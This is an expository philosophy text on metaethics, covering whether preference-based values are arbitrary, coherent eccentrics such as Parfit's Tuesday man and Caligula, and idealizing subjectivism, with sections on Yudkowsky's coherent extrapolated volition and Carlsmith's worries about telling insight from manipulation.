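Together, the four arguments make realism harder to defend. Realists must explain how independent values are connected to people's motives, to the rest of nature and to the history that produced our judgments, and all the explanations they have given are disputed. But the arguments overlap, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence. Mackie's relativity argument and Street's dilemma share the idea that we can explain moral beliefs without moral facts. Hume's argument and one reading of the queerness argument both require that moral judgments, or moral facts, necessarily move people, so the possibility of the unmoved Ben would undermine both. Street needs only the weaker claim that judgments usually moved our ancestors. The arguments also weaken realism more than they support the preference view, since someone who accepts them could become an error theorist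 instead.

None of these arguments settles whether people's values would converge. Mackie saw that people might come to agree in their values even though valuing is only something people do, but he wrote that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity." Current differences between moral codes don't show whether people would still disagree if they knew more. Shared evolution gives people similar starting attitudes, but these include a preference for one's own children and an urge to retaliate as well as sympathy. And if reflection can only test some attitudes against others, as Street argues, then whether people would converge depends on whether the attitudes they start with are similar enough.

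## Whether values that rest on preferences are arbitrary

"Arbitrary" can mean at least five things, and the preference view implies that morality is arbitrary in only some of these senses. Many people reject the view because they think it would make morality arbitrary. If keeping hens in cages is wrong only because people care about hens, they say, then opposing it is no more serious than following a fashion.

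| What "arbitrary" can mean | Example |
|---|---|
| Chosen at will | Someone asked for a number between one and ten says "seven" |
| Lacking a cause | A radioactive atom decays today and not tomorrow, if nothing makes it do so |
| Lacking a reason | A teacher fails every student whose surname begins with M |
| Dependent on accidents of history | People in Britain drive on the left |
| No better than any alternative | A shopper takes one of two identical cans of soup |

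People don't choose their values at will. Anna can't decide to enjoy the sight of a caged hen, just as someone who hates the sound of squeaking chalk can't decide to like it. One person also can't abolish a value that many people share. Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, compares values to money, which also depends on what people believe and do. If a man rejects the principle that all humans have equal dignity, other people will still hold it and blame him for violating it. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, makes a similar comparison between grammar and social norms such as waiting in line. English grammar could have been different, and it changes over the centuries, but no single speaker can decide to change it.

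Values also have causes, including evolution, upbringing and experience, so they do depend on accidents of history. If human biology or culture had developed differently, people would probably have cared about different things. Most defenders of the preference view accept this, although Kantian constructivists think some values would have stayed the same.

Whether values lack reasons is a harder question. Anna objects to the cages because the hens suffer, which is a good reason. If Ben asks why suffering matters, she may have nothing to add. On the preference view, reasons eventually run out, leaving something a person simply cares about. But realists run out of reasons too. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, argues that we should expect the most basic normative truths to have no further explanation. We may be unable to explain why two plus two must equal four, but this doesn't make us doubt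 it. Both sides therefore stop giving reasons at some point, the realist at a truth that Anna's attitude gets right and the defender of the preference view at the attitude itself.

Finally, the preference view implies that no standard is independent of everyone's attitudes, so kindness can't be better than cruelty by such a standard. It doesn't follow that Anna should regard kindness and cruelty as equally good. To call two things equally good is to evaluate them, and in her evaluation kindness is far better. Unlike the shopper, who doesn't care which can of soup he gets, Anna cares a great deal about what happens to the hens.

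### Ice cream and cruelty

The American philosopher Julia Driver discusses a matter of taste in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (Kirchin 2017). Chloe chooses vanilla ice cream over chocolate because she likes it better, and Roger chooses chocolate for the same reason. Driver thinks that neither choice is arbitrary, since liking a flavor is a good reason to choose it, and that neither person has grounds to criticize the other.

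Now suppose that vanilla becomes expensive and a harmless pill would make Chloe prefer chocolate. She might as well take it, because she wanted vanilla for the pleasure of eating it, and chocolate would then give her the same pleasure for less money. Suppose another pill would cure Anna of her horror at the cages. It would save her a lot of distress, but she would probably refuse it, because the hens would suffer as much as before and she would no longer try to help them. She wants the hens not to suffer, whether or not she minds, so she also wants to go on minding.

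This is a real difference between moral attitudes and tastes, and the preference view can accommodate it. But it doesn't show that Anna's attitude is correct. A man proud of his cruelty could refuse, for a parallel reason, a pill that would make him kind.

### Eccentrics who make no mistakes

Philosophers have invented several characters, known as ideally coherent eccentrics, who have repugnant or bizarre values but make no factual or logical mistakes. If all values depend on attitudes, it is hard to see what is wrong with theirs, except that other people don't share them.

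The oldest example comes from Hume, who wrote that a man who would rather see "the destruction of the whole world" than get a scratch on his finger is not going against reason. Hume thought that reason can't contradict any desire, so he could say this and still call the preference monstrous. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replied that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing, so a desire can be irrational because it gives its owner no good reason to act. If people have most reason to do whatever they would want when fully informed and thinking clearly, it could be rational for someone with the preference Hume described to switch on a doomsday machine to avoid a scratch.

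Parfit saw two ways to take the answer that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a desire. It could be true by definition, but then whoever defines "thinking clearly" has already decided which desires are irrational. Or it could be a prediction about people, which is hard to check. Even if the prediction were correct, Parfit thought, a complete theory of rationality should say what would be wrong with the desire if somebody had it.

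In his later *Responses*, Parfit argued that Hume didn't really believe his own famous passage, where Hume adds that it isn't contrary to reason for people to prefer their own lesser good to their greater good. Elsewhere Hume complained that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than the habit of preferring the near to the remote. This is severe criticism, but Hume could have meant that people who give in to this habit later regret it, which is a criticism based on their own attitudes.

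Parfit's best-known example of an odd preference is a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will be his, that it will hurt just as much, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain like anyone else. Because nobody else gets hurt, the example tests the preference view without involving morality.

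Parfit thought this man was irrational because he draws an arbitrary line, and compared him with two others. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. The other gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his house but ignores those a quarter of a mile farther out. Each man's concern drops sharply at a boundary that makes no difference to the suffering. Parfit contrasted them with people who love or hate cold showers, whose likes and dislikes can't be irrational.

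So the charge of arbitrariness can apply to particular values without applying to values in general. Someone who holds the preference view can often make the charge too, because most people want a reason for the distinctions they make. The Tuesday man is a problem for this view because he doesn't want one.

### Street's defense of the Tuesday man

Street defended him in a 2009 article. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply by the philosopher Richard Chappell, Street distinguished two versions of the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. He spends the rest of the week arranging for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangements. He is then almost like several people in conflict, and what seems wrong may be how the others treat the one who suffers.

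In the other version, Street calls the man Indy. He is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it, like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Street argued that Indy no longer seems clearly irrational when we imagine him vividly, because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays in the ordinary way.

Chappell objected that this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his preferences may be responding to a difference in how the pain feels, and there is nothing strange about preferring pain that doesn't bother you. For a proper test, the pain has to feel the same and the man has to care about the date as such. Chappell therefore offered Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

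1. Intense suffering on Tuesday, with Indy brainwashed if necessary into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
2. Moderate suffering on Wednesday.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is as hard to understand as Parfit's original character. Chappell concluded that real indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

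The objection succeeds against Street's description of Indy but is less effective against the view Street was defending. Street could accept that the man who chooses Tuesday is baffling and still deny that he is making a mistake. Chappell's evidence for the mistake is an intuition, and Street's supporters may doubt that our intuitions are reliable about a mind so unlike any we have met.

Parfit later made a simpler argument that doesn't rely on the Tuesday example. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument. Its premises are that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony and that theories based on people's attitudes can't account for this, and it concludes that those theories are false. Sobel accepts the first premise. A subjectivist who accepts it could reply that people in agony desperately want it to stop, and that this future desire gives them a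 reason today. But then the subjectivist has to explain why someone must heed a desire that they don't yet have and don't care about. If the answer is that everyone simply must, the theory now includes a requirement that doesn't depend on present attitudes.

### The grass-counter and Caligula

John Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems and has no wish to do anything else. Rawls accepted that a good life for this man does consist of counting grass. Many people find that sad but not absurd. The man enjoys himself and harms nobody, and it would be odd to insist that he do something that bores him instead. The preference view therefore remains fairly plausible in this case as a theory of what is good for a person.

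Caligula's values are much harder to accept. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* cites the American philosopher Allan Gibbard, whose 1999 article on Korsgaard's lectures discusses him. This Caligula wants above all to torture people for fun, and his values are perfectly coherent. Parfit's point about arbitrary lines doesn't apply to him, since he may be willing to torture anyone, on any day, at any distance. Parfit allowed in 1984 that a complete lack of concern for others, though deplorable, might not be irrational. A realist who criticizes Caligula's values as irrational needs the stronger claim that torture is not worth wanting, whatever Caligula wants.

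Street accepts that such a person could exist and would have conclusive reasons to torture, since he has no commitment deep enough to count against it. But coherence is a demanding standard, and people can be badly wrong about their own reasons. On Street's account, a woman who thinks she must get to Rome immediately has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realized that only a plane will get her there in time. If she is allergic to nuts and wants to eat a bowl of chili that contains them, her deeper commitment to a long and healthy life outweighs that desire. The historical Caligula, whose own guards killed him, probably had good reasons, given his own values, to behave better.

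Someone who accepts the example can also condemn Caligula. His victims have strong reason to escape, and everyone else has reason to stop him. Street has to give up only the claim that Caligula is overlooking a reason to stop. That is still a serious loss, because people who say that a torturer ought to stop usually mean that he has a reason to stop, not just that others have a reason to make him.

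The same problem arises for people who care too little. Someone who could save a drowning child without losing anything, but who sees nothing in favor of doing so, might have no reason to do it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adds a problem about people whose judgments are incoherent. A muddled diner might think he ought to have the soup instead of the salad, and also the salad instead of the soup. On Street's theory, judgments that conflict so directly aren't genuine judgments, so they give him no reasons. He may then have no reason to choose either dish, although both are cheap and tasty. Most people would say he has some reason to choose each dish and is wrong only in thinking that either reason settles the matter.

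### Whether practical reason rules Caligula out

Kantian constructivists think they can avoid this conclusion without becoming realists. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons has already accepted a commitment that excludes torture. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, they need some conception of who they are, such as parent, friend or emperor, that makes some things worth doing.
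3. Such a conception gives them reasons only because they are reflective beings who need reasons in order to act. Korsgaard calls this capacity their humanity.
4. So anyone who acts for reasons must value their own humanity.
5. With a further argument, anyone who values their own humanity must value other people's too.

If this argument works, Caligula contradicts himself by treating his own capacity to set goals as a source of reasons while destroying the same capacity in his victims. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls the result "a very strong form of intersubjectivity." Moral truths would still depend on people's points of view, but some would hold from every possible one.

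Street replies that the claim "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" can mean two things. It could mean that every agent has a reason to value their humanity, whatever else they care about, which is the sort of independent truth that constructivists set out to avoid. Or it could be about what the word "agent" means, as "a parent must have a child" is about what "parent" means. In that case someone who doesn't value their humanity isn't an agent, and nothing follows about what they have reason to do.

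Some Kantians answer by appealing to a principle Street already accepts, that people who want an end have a reason to take the necessary means. Some means, such as staying alive, are necessary for nearly any end, so everyone who wants anything has a reason to take them. This is a good reply, but it gives Caligula a reason to protect only his own life and abilities, not his victims'. Kantians still need to show that valuing his own humanity commits him to valuing other people's. A Humean can say that Caligula values his own humanity because it is his, which may be selfish but isn't obviously inconsistent.

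Walden thinks both sides overlook the habits of thought that people absorb from their society, which lie between the bare ability to reason and a person's particular likes and dislikes. For example, someone who has absorbed the norm of waiting in line doesn't weigh the benefits of pushing in, because it doesn't occur to them as an option. Walden argues that such habits may help determine what a person has reason to do, even though the habits could have been different. This could give nearly all actual people more reasons in common than their desires suggest. The argument wouldn't apply to a Caligula who had never absorbed the habits, and philosophers can always imagine one.

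Guardo imagines someone who is eccentric about belief too. Shannon normally follows the evidence but makes an exception for conclusions that would make her severely depressed. Street holds that reasons for belief also depend on attitudes, and has claimed that everyone, whatever their values, has conclusive reason to accept constructivism. Guardo points out that Shannon might not. If realism is true, Street's evolutionary argument leads to the conclusion that most of our value judgments are probably false, which would depress Shannon. By her own standards, then, she has no reason to draw that conclusion and can remain a realist. Guardo thinks this matters little in practice, since actual realists accept ordinary standards of evidence. But it means Street can't claim an argument that binds every possible thinker, the kind Korsgaard wanted.

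### If everyone came to like torture

Caligula is one man, and the rest of us can condemn him. Critics of the preference view often ask what would happen if everyone became like him:

1. If the preference view is true, then torture would be right if everyone came to like it.
2. Torture would not be right even then.
3. So the preference view is false.

One reply is to fix the standard to the attitudes that people actually have. Suppose "red" describes whatever looks red to people with eyes like ours. If a virus changed everyone's eyes so that tomatoes looked green, tomatoes would still be red, because the standard is how they look to people with eyes like ours now. Philosophers call this rigidifying. If "wrong" works the same way, it describes whatever people as they actually are would disapprove of. We disapprove of torture in the imagined world, so on this reply it would be wrong there,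 and the first premise is false.

This gives the right answer, but people who loved torture could also fix the word "right" to their own attitudes. They could then say, truly in their sense, that torture would be right even if everyone hated it. Rigidifying doesn't explain why our standard is better than theirs. It also suggests that we and they wouldn't be contradicting each other, which is Moore's sugar problem again. And if the standard is whatever people feel today, it is hard to see how today's feelings could be mistaken. A defender can fix the standard to what people would feel after reflection, but that requires an account of reflection.

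Driver tells a story that helps explain why the reply feels like a trick. Bob, who eats meat, reflects that he could have been a cow, and the thought makes him kinder toward cows, so he stops eating them. Then he reads some philosophy and becomes convinced that he is necessarily human and couldn't have been a cow. It would be very odd for him to conclude that the suffering of cows doesn't matter. Driver argues that, in the same way, the thought that we might have had utterly different emotions poses a challenge that remains even if we prove that morality couldn't have been otherwise. Rigidifying makes "torture is wrong" true in every imagined world, but the objectors were worried about what supports our standard in the actual world.

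Blackburn replies differently, treating "if everyone came to like torture, it would be right" as a moral claim, and a bad one. Someone who sincerely asserted it would be prepared to approve of torture if it became popular, and most people are not. They object to torture because of what it does to the victims, who would be in just as much pain if everyone enjoyed watching. We do accept some similar claims, such as that burping at the table would stop being rude if everyone came to like it. So we can ask of any kind of act whether its wrongness depends on what people think of it. Blackburn's point is that this is a moral question, which we answer with the attitudes we have.

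This explains why an expressivist can sincerely reject the first premise. It helps subjectivists less, because the premise seems to follow from their theory. It also uses a moral word inside an "if" sentence, so it needs a solution to the Frege–Geach problem. It won't satisfy a critic who wants to know whether our attitudes are any better than the torturers' from a position outside both. Blackburn would say that nobody can evaluate anything from such a position. If he is right, the critic's question has no answer. A realist will say that it has one, and that Blackburn has only described how people feel about torture.

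The strength of people's conviction on this point doesn't favor either side. Driver discusses a very short story in which Craig kills Jack and Jill because their argument is holding up traffic, and the narrator says Craig did the right thing. Readers who accept talking mice in fiction balk at the narrator's judgment. A realist may say they balk because the story describes something impossible, like a world in which two plus two equals five. Driver thinks they are unwilling to set aside their deepest moral commitments even in imagination. Anna's refusal of the pill suggests this unwillingness is common.

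### Driver on contingency

Driver accepts that moral norms are contingent, meaning that they could have been different, but denies that this makes them arbitrary in any damaging way. Chloe's liking for vanilla is contingent, but it still gives her a good reason to choose vanilla. Moral reasons would be arbitrary in a damaging way if they were idiosyncratic, so that each person's quirks settled what was right for them. Driver thinks moral reasons aren't idiosyncratic, because they depend on something people share.

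This part of the argument comes from Hume. People care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers. But if everyone judged only from their own position, they couldn't discuss conduct on reasonable terms. So they learn to judge from a general point of view that leaves out their private interests. In Hume's example, people can admire an enemy city's strong fortifications while wishing them destroyed. Similarly, Driver imagines that Samantha has no desire to give to Oxfam but sincerely recognizes that she has a reason to. Driver argues that social beings who evaluate one another need such a standard, and that it gives everyone reasons that don't depend on their individual desires. On this view, Caligula has no reason to torture anyone, because his desire couldn't survive scrutiny from the general point of view.

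One can fairly ask why Caligula should care about that point of view. If he lives among other people and argues with them about how to behave, he seems to rely on a shared standard, but he might use it only when it suits him. The Kantian philosopher Carla Bagnoli objects that Humeans like Driver recognize, but do not fully justify, the claim of some moral judgments to authority over everyone. Driver also admits a risk of circularity, since a theory that starts from beings who already sympathize with one another may already assume morality. Driver answers that sympathy is a natural fact about humans, not a moral assumption. That would explain why most people accept moral norms, but it is less clear that it gives someone without sympathy a reason to accept them.

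Driver concedes that there may be rational beings whom these norms don't bind, such as creatures with no social life and perhaps extreme psychopaths. There might even be a species that wanted to suffer, and human standards would give its members no reason to stop. Driver compares this with the debate about free will. Many philosophers hold that people act freely when they act on their own desires without coercion, even if earlier causes determined those desires. Some people want a deeper freedom than that, but it may be impossible.

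Driver also doubts that necessary moral truths would be any less arbitrary. Every even number greater than two that anyone has checked is the sum of two primes. Driver suggests that this could be true of all such numbers without a unified explanation, which would make it both necessary and a kind of accident. If "pain is bad" is also necessary and has no explanation, Driver asks why it isn't arbitrary too. Parfit replied that he called such truths necessary because he couldn't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong, not because he was looking for reassurance.

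## What counts as reflection: the idea of idealized values

Few defenders of the preference view hold that a thing is good for people just because they want it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A gives Fred what he asked for but doesn't help him.

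People also make mistakes about themselves. Ben might defend the cages mainly because his father kept hens, and lose interest in defending them once he noticed this. Other mistakes are logical. Suppose someone prefers a vacation in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. They would pay a little to swap each ticket for one they like better, and after three swaps they would have their original ticket and less money. Sometimes people know the facts but don't take them in. A woman who has read that a donation would save several lives may buy a piano instead, though she would have given the money away if she had met the people it would save.

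A theory that treats every attitude as correct can't explain these mistakes. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this objection to simple relativism. If disapproving of an act is enough to make it wrong for you, you can't be mistaken or improve, and you have no reason to think again. But Anna still considers the question of the cages open after she has checked how she feels today.

Many subjectivists therefore appeal to improved attitudes. According to idealizing subjectivism, a thing is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. A realist can agree that Anna would value the right things if she knew everything, but would say that she was detecting their value, whereas an idealizing subjectivist would say that her improved attitudes make those things valuable.

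Telling Fred that the diamond is in box B doesn't change his aim, since he wanted the diamond all along, but showing Ben why he defends the cages changes what he cares about. Hardly anyone objects to correcting Fred's belief. It is much less obvious what could make a change in someone's aims count as a correction.

### The main proposals

The best-known theories differ over whose attitudes count and how to improve them.

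| Theory | Whose attitudes count | What improves them |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer (Roderick Firth) | An imagined spectator, the same for everyone | Knowing all nonmoral facts, imagining everything vividly, having no personal stake or passions, being consistent |
| Dispositional theory of value (David Lewis) | The speaker and people with similar dispositions | Imagining the thing fully and accurately |
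| Ideal adviser (Peter Railton, Michael Smith) | A better version of the person, who advises the actual one | Full information and freedom from errors of reasoning |
| Reflective equilibrium (John Rawls) | The person | Adjusting judgments and principles until they fit together |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Humanity as a whole | More knowledge, more thought, more time together, and becoming the people we wish we were |

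On Firth's 1952 theory, "caging hens is wrong" means that any ideal observer would disapprove of caging hens. Firth gave the observer knowledge of nonmoral facts only, because defining wrongness in terms of knowledge of right and wrong would be circular. Anna and Ben are talking about the same observer, so they really do contradict each other, and Moore's sugar problem doesn't arise as long as all ideal observers would react alike. The theory's weak point is that nobody knows how such a being would react. Ben can try to ignore his grocery bill, but he can't imagine knowing everything. Firth also made the observer disinterested, so the definition already contains a good deal of morality.

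In 1989, Lewis proposed a less demanding standard. He held that to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who wishes his craving would stop, for example, wants to smoke but doesn't value smoking. On this theory, something is a value if we would value it when we imagined it as fully as possible. Lewis didn't require us to be impartial. Nor did he require us to know every fact, since most facts have no bearing on what a thing would be like.

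Railton and Smith ask what the improved self would want for the person as he or she actually is. The two can have different needs, since a lost hiker needs a map that someone who knew everything would not. In an example that Smith borrowed from the philosopher Gary Watson, a squash player is so angry about losing that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands. But as he is, he might lose control if he walked over, so a good adviser would tell him to leave the court. Railton used the idea to define what is good for a person, and Smith used it to define what people have reason to do.

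Rawls described a process instead of an imaginary person. People start with the moral judgments they are most confident about, look for general principles that explain them, and revise the judgments or the principles until they fit. Rawls used this process to justify a theory of justice. Some subjectivists go further and hold that reaching a judgment at the end of the process makes it true for the person who reached it.

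### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, proposed that an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans should predict what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. If its programmers instead gave it a list of moral rules, they might get the rules wrong.

Under those conditions people would know more, as Fred would if he looked inside the boxes. They would have more time and ability to think. They would also be "more the people we wished we were." In another example, Fred wants to kill a man named Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of what Fred wants on reflection. People would also have "grown up farther together," which means that the system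 would predict how they would influence one another instead of modeling each person thinking alone. It would ignore any desire that the person who has it would want ignored, and it would rewrite its own procedure if people would want that.

Yudkowsky recognized that such predictions could be unreliable and proposed three measures of how much to trust them. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

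Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, Yudkowsky's first answer was that the system should act only on strong agreement. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity toward one particular future. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the future depended on decisions people hadn't yet made, the system should leave their options open. If human wishes were too chaotic to predict at all, it should shut down safely.

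Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky argued against including the rules about agreement in the starting procedure. He thought they might suit a society that people had already chosen to live in, but at the start they would be too hard to remove, because people would have to compromise over whether to keep compromising. He thought the starting procedure should be used mainly to find out what procedure people would want next. This doesn't resolve the conflict, since people may also disagree about procedures.

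Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that this proposal still makes what people would want the standard of correctness. If idealized humans approved of some benevolent lies, a system that followed Yudkowsky's plan would tell those lies. Kazeev and Phan would require AI systems to be accurate, competent, honest and lawful whatever humanity's extrapolated wishes were, because almost any goal depends on these qualities. But they describe this as a claim about means, not ends. If people who had reflected fully would rather hear an occasional kind lie, a defender of the preference view will ask whose attitudes make telling one wrong.

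### A suit and two children

An example based on a famous argument by the philosopher Peter Singer shows how much these theories leave open. Suppose a woman called Clara makes three judgments:

1. If a child is drowning in front of her, she must wade in, even if it ruins her suit.
2. She may buy a new suit instead of spending the money on saving a child far away.
3. There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

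Any two of these judgments are consistent, but all three together are not. Clara can give up the second and conclude that she has to spend the money on the distant child. She can give up the first and conclude that she may let the nearby child drown. Or she can give up the third and say that the cases differ, perhaps because nobody else can reach the child in the pond while thousands of people could help the distant child. To be consistent, she has to give up at least one judgment, but it could be any of the three.

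More facts might help. If the charity wasted her money, the cases would obviously differ and she could keep the first two judgments. So suppose that the charity is reliable, the money would save a child, and Clara knows it. She could still drop whichever judgment she is least sure of. If she is 99% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third, she drops the third and concludes that the cases differ. But if she had first spent a week with parents whose children the charity had saved, her confidence in the second might have fallen to 50%, and she might have dropped that one instead. If she had spent the week thinking about how the same argument would apply to her next suit, her vacation and most of her salary, she might have become even surer that the cases differ. If she did both, the order might affect her conclusion.

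The theories give different results, depending on what is built into each. Firth's observer would imagine the distant child's death as vividly as the near one and would have no stake in the suit, so it would probably give up the second judgment. But that result depends largely on the observer's lack of self-interest, and Clara may ask why she should judge as if she had no special stake in her own life. Lewis would have her imagine the child's death vividly, but also what it would be like to give up everything she could spare. An ideal adviser would start from Clara's own character, which is what pulls her in different directions. Yudkowsky's procedure would take into account whether she wishes she were more generous.

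Reflective equilibrium doesn't settle the matter either, because Clara could reach an equilibrium by any of the three routes. She will be reluctant to say that distance matters if she gives a lot of weight to simple general principles, and reluctant to say that buying a suit is wrong if she gives more weight to common sense about particular cases. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because they expect them to be true. A subjectivist can't give that reason for preferring simplicity in ethics, because on that view there is no moral truth for a theory to match until the process is finished.

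### Why an anti-realist should idealize at all

In a 2005 article, Enoch argued that subjectivists have no good reason to improve anyone's attitudes. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to change a watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, informing and calming Anna makes sense if her attitudes are supposed to detect what is valuable. But if her attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why her calm, informed attitudes should have more authority than her current ones.

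Subjectivists could say that idealization gives more plausible answers. Enoch responded that this is ad hoc, because they began with actual attitudes, disliked the results and changed the theory to avoid them. Subjectivists could also say, as Lewis did, that people ordinarily try to imagine an option fully before deciding whether it is good. Enoch replied that people do this because they tacitly believe in independent values and are trying to detect them. He conceded that his objection is weaker against subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value, and several prominent idealizers do admit this.

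Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives a reason for idealizing that doesn't rely on independent values. A desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, a desire for something other than what the person will get. A woman who hopes to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing how badly suited they are, wants the marriage she imagines. If a person's desires determine what is good for her, the ones that count should be desires for things as they really are.

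Sobel compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have people cleanse their palates, make sure they are equally hungry for each sample, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. They don't need to know in advance which flavor ought to win. The fact they are trying to get right is what each flavor tastes like. Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted idealization to rig the results, because nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want.

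The reply is convincing for the kinds of mistake it covers. It explains why Clara should know whether the charity works and what the child's death would be like, but not why she should be disinterested, as Firth required, or more like the person she wishes she were. It also doesn't help her choose among her three judgments once she has an accurate picture of everything.

It is also unclear whether anyone could have an accurate picture of every option. Sobel argued earlier that a person can't compare all their possible first kisses by trying them, because after a few they could no longer experience one as a first kiss. Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel's defense and answered it in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

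### Which procedure is the right one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has been drawn to idealizing subjectivism, asks how to choose among the many ways of improving a person. The choice would be easy for a robot with the goal "make paperclips" written in its memory, because its designers could make it smarter and check that the goal hadn't changed. But human values are spread across a tangle of desires, habits and principles, and idealizing subjectivism defines a person's values as whatever the improvement procedure produces. So nobody can require the procedure to leave those values unchanged. Some restriction is still needed, because a blow to the head could also give someone new and perfectly consistent values.

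One option is to fix the procedure independently of the person, most obviously by requiring full information. Carlsmith worries that a fully informed person would be very strange. He imagines "galaxy Joe," a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal to ordinary Joe, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe can create either that world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

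Ordinary Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe, but it isn't clear that this gives him a reason to agree now. Few people would decide whether to put a dog to sleep based on what it would think if it had a galaxy-sized brain. A defender could say that humans already want to understand more, and dogs don't. That is a fair reply, but it makes the authority of full information depend on what a person wants, so the procedure is no longer independent of the person. And if Hume is right that people can't learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how they could learn it from all of them.

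Another option is to use whatever procedure the person endorses. This fits the spirit of subjectivism, but people can be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Clara, for example, may have no settled view of how much weight to give simple principles. It is also hard to justify giving people's views about procedure this authority. Suppose a man wants a colleague to fail and also wants to be rid of that desire. Most theories give priority to the wish to be rid of it, but both desires are his, so that priority needs a justification. Some people would also endorse a bad procedure, such as one that keeps them from ever reading anything that might change their minds. If their endorsement settled the matter, they couldn't be mistaken about how to reflect, and the infallibility that made simple relativism unattractive would return.

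It is circular to reply that such people wouldn't choose that procedure if they had reflected more, because this relies on the remaining option, using the procedure that the person's idealized self would choose. It is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting method to choose one by the best voting method. Requiring only that people endorse a procedure after going through it doesn't help, because effective brainwashing would leave its victims grateful for it. There is also no obvious place to stop checking. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good standard, a hundred copies thinking for a million years seem better.

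Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. The system can't find out how people want it to predict their wishes until it has some way of predicting them, so programmers have to supply a first version. He hoped that a decent first version would lead to a better one, but allowed that different first versions might lead to different final versions, each acceptable by its own standards.

### Telling insight from manipulation

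The most concrete difficulty Carlsmith raises is that some experiences change people's values. A hypothetical novel turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. If reflection includes reading everything, her idealized self has read the novel and is an egoist. That idealized self would say the novel had helped her see the truth, while her present self would call it brainwashing.

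Imagine a machine that produces bliss. People who try it usually come to think that time in the machine is the best thing in life. Someone who cares more about friendship and achievement might be missing something that the machine would reveal, or might just become addicted. A realist can say that insight brings people closer to the true values while manipulation leads them away, although it may be hard to tell which has happened. A subjectivist needs another way to distinguish insight from manipulation.

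One test is whether the method could have convinced the person of anything. If a gifted speaker could have made the altruist believe the opposite just as easily, the merits of her new belief played no part in convincing her. But people become attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. The test also fails to catch the novel, because its effect depends on its content. Subjectivists could add a rule that a process is legitimate if the person would agree to it beforehand, knowing exactly how it would change her. That rule protects the altruist, but it would equally protect a bigot who refuses to meet the people he despises because he knows he would come to like them.

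### When a person's judgments give no answer

If no procedure for idealizing values has special authority, a person may have several idealized selves that want different things. Street's constructivism faces a sharper version of this problem. In the example of the muddled diner, a man's contradictory judgments about soup and salad seemed to leave him with no reason to choose either.

A constructivist might answer that the diner also thinks he ought to eat lunch, and that this gives him a reason to take anything that would count as lunch. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* objects that this relies on the doubtful principle that people who ought to achieve something have a reason to do anything that would be enough to achieve it. Killing yourself would end your hunger, but most people firmly believe they have no reason to do it. The constructivist could make an exception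 for means that a person sees no reason to take. But if the exception also covered necessary means, Street's traveler, who saw no reason to board a plane, would no longer have a reason to go to Rome. Limiting the exception to means that aren't necessary avoids this result, but the article calls that limit ad hoc.

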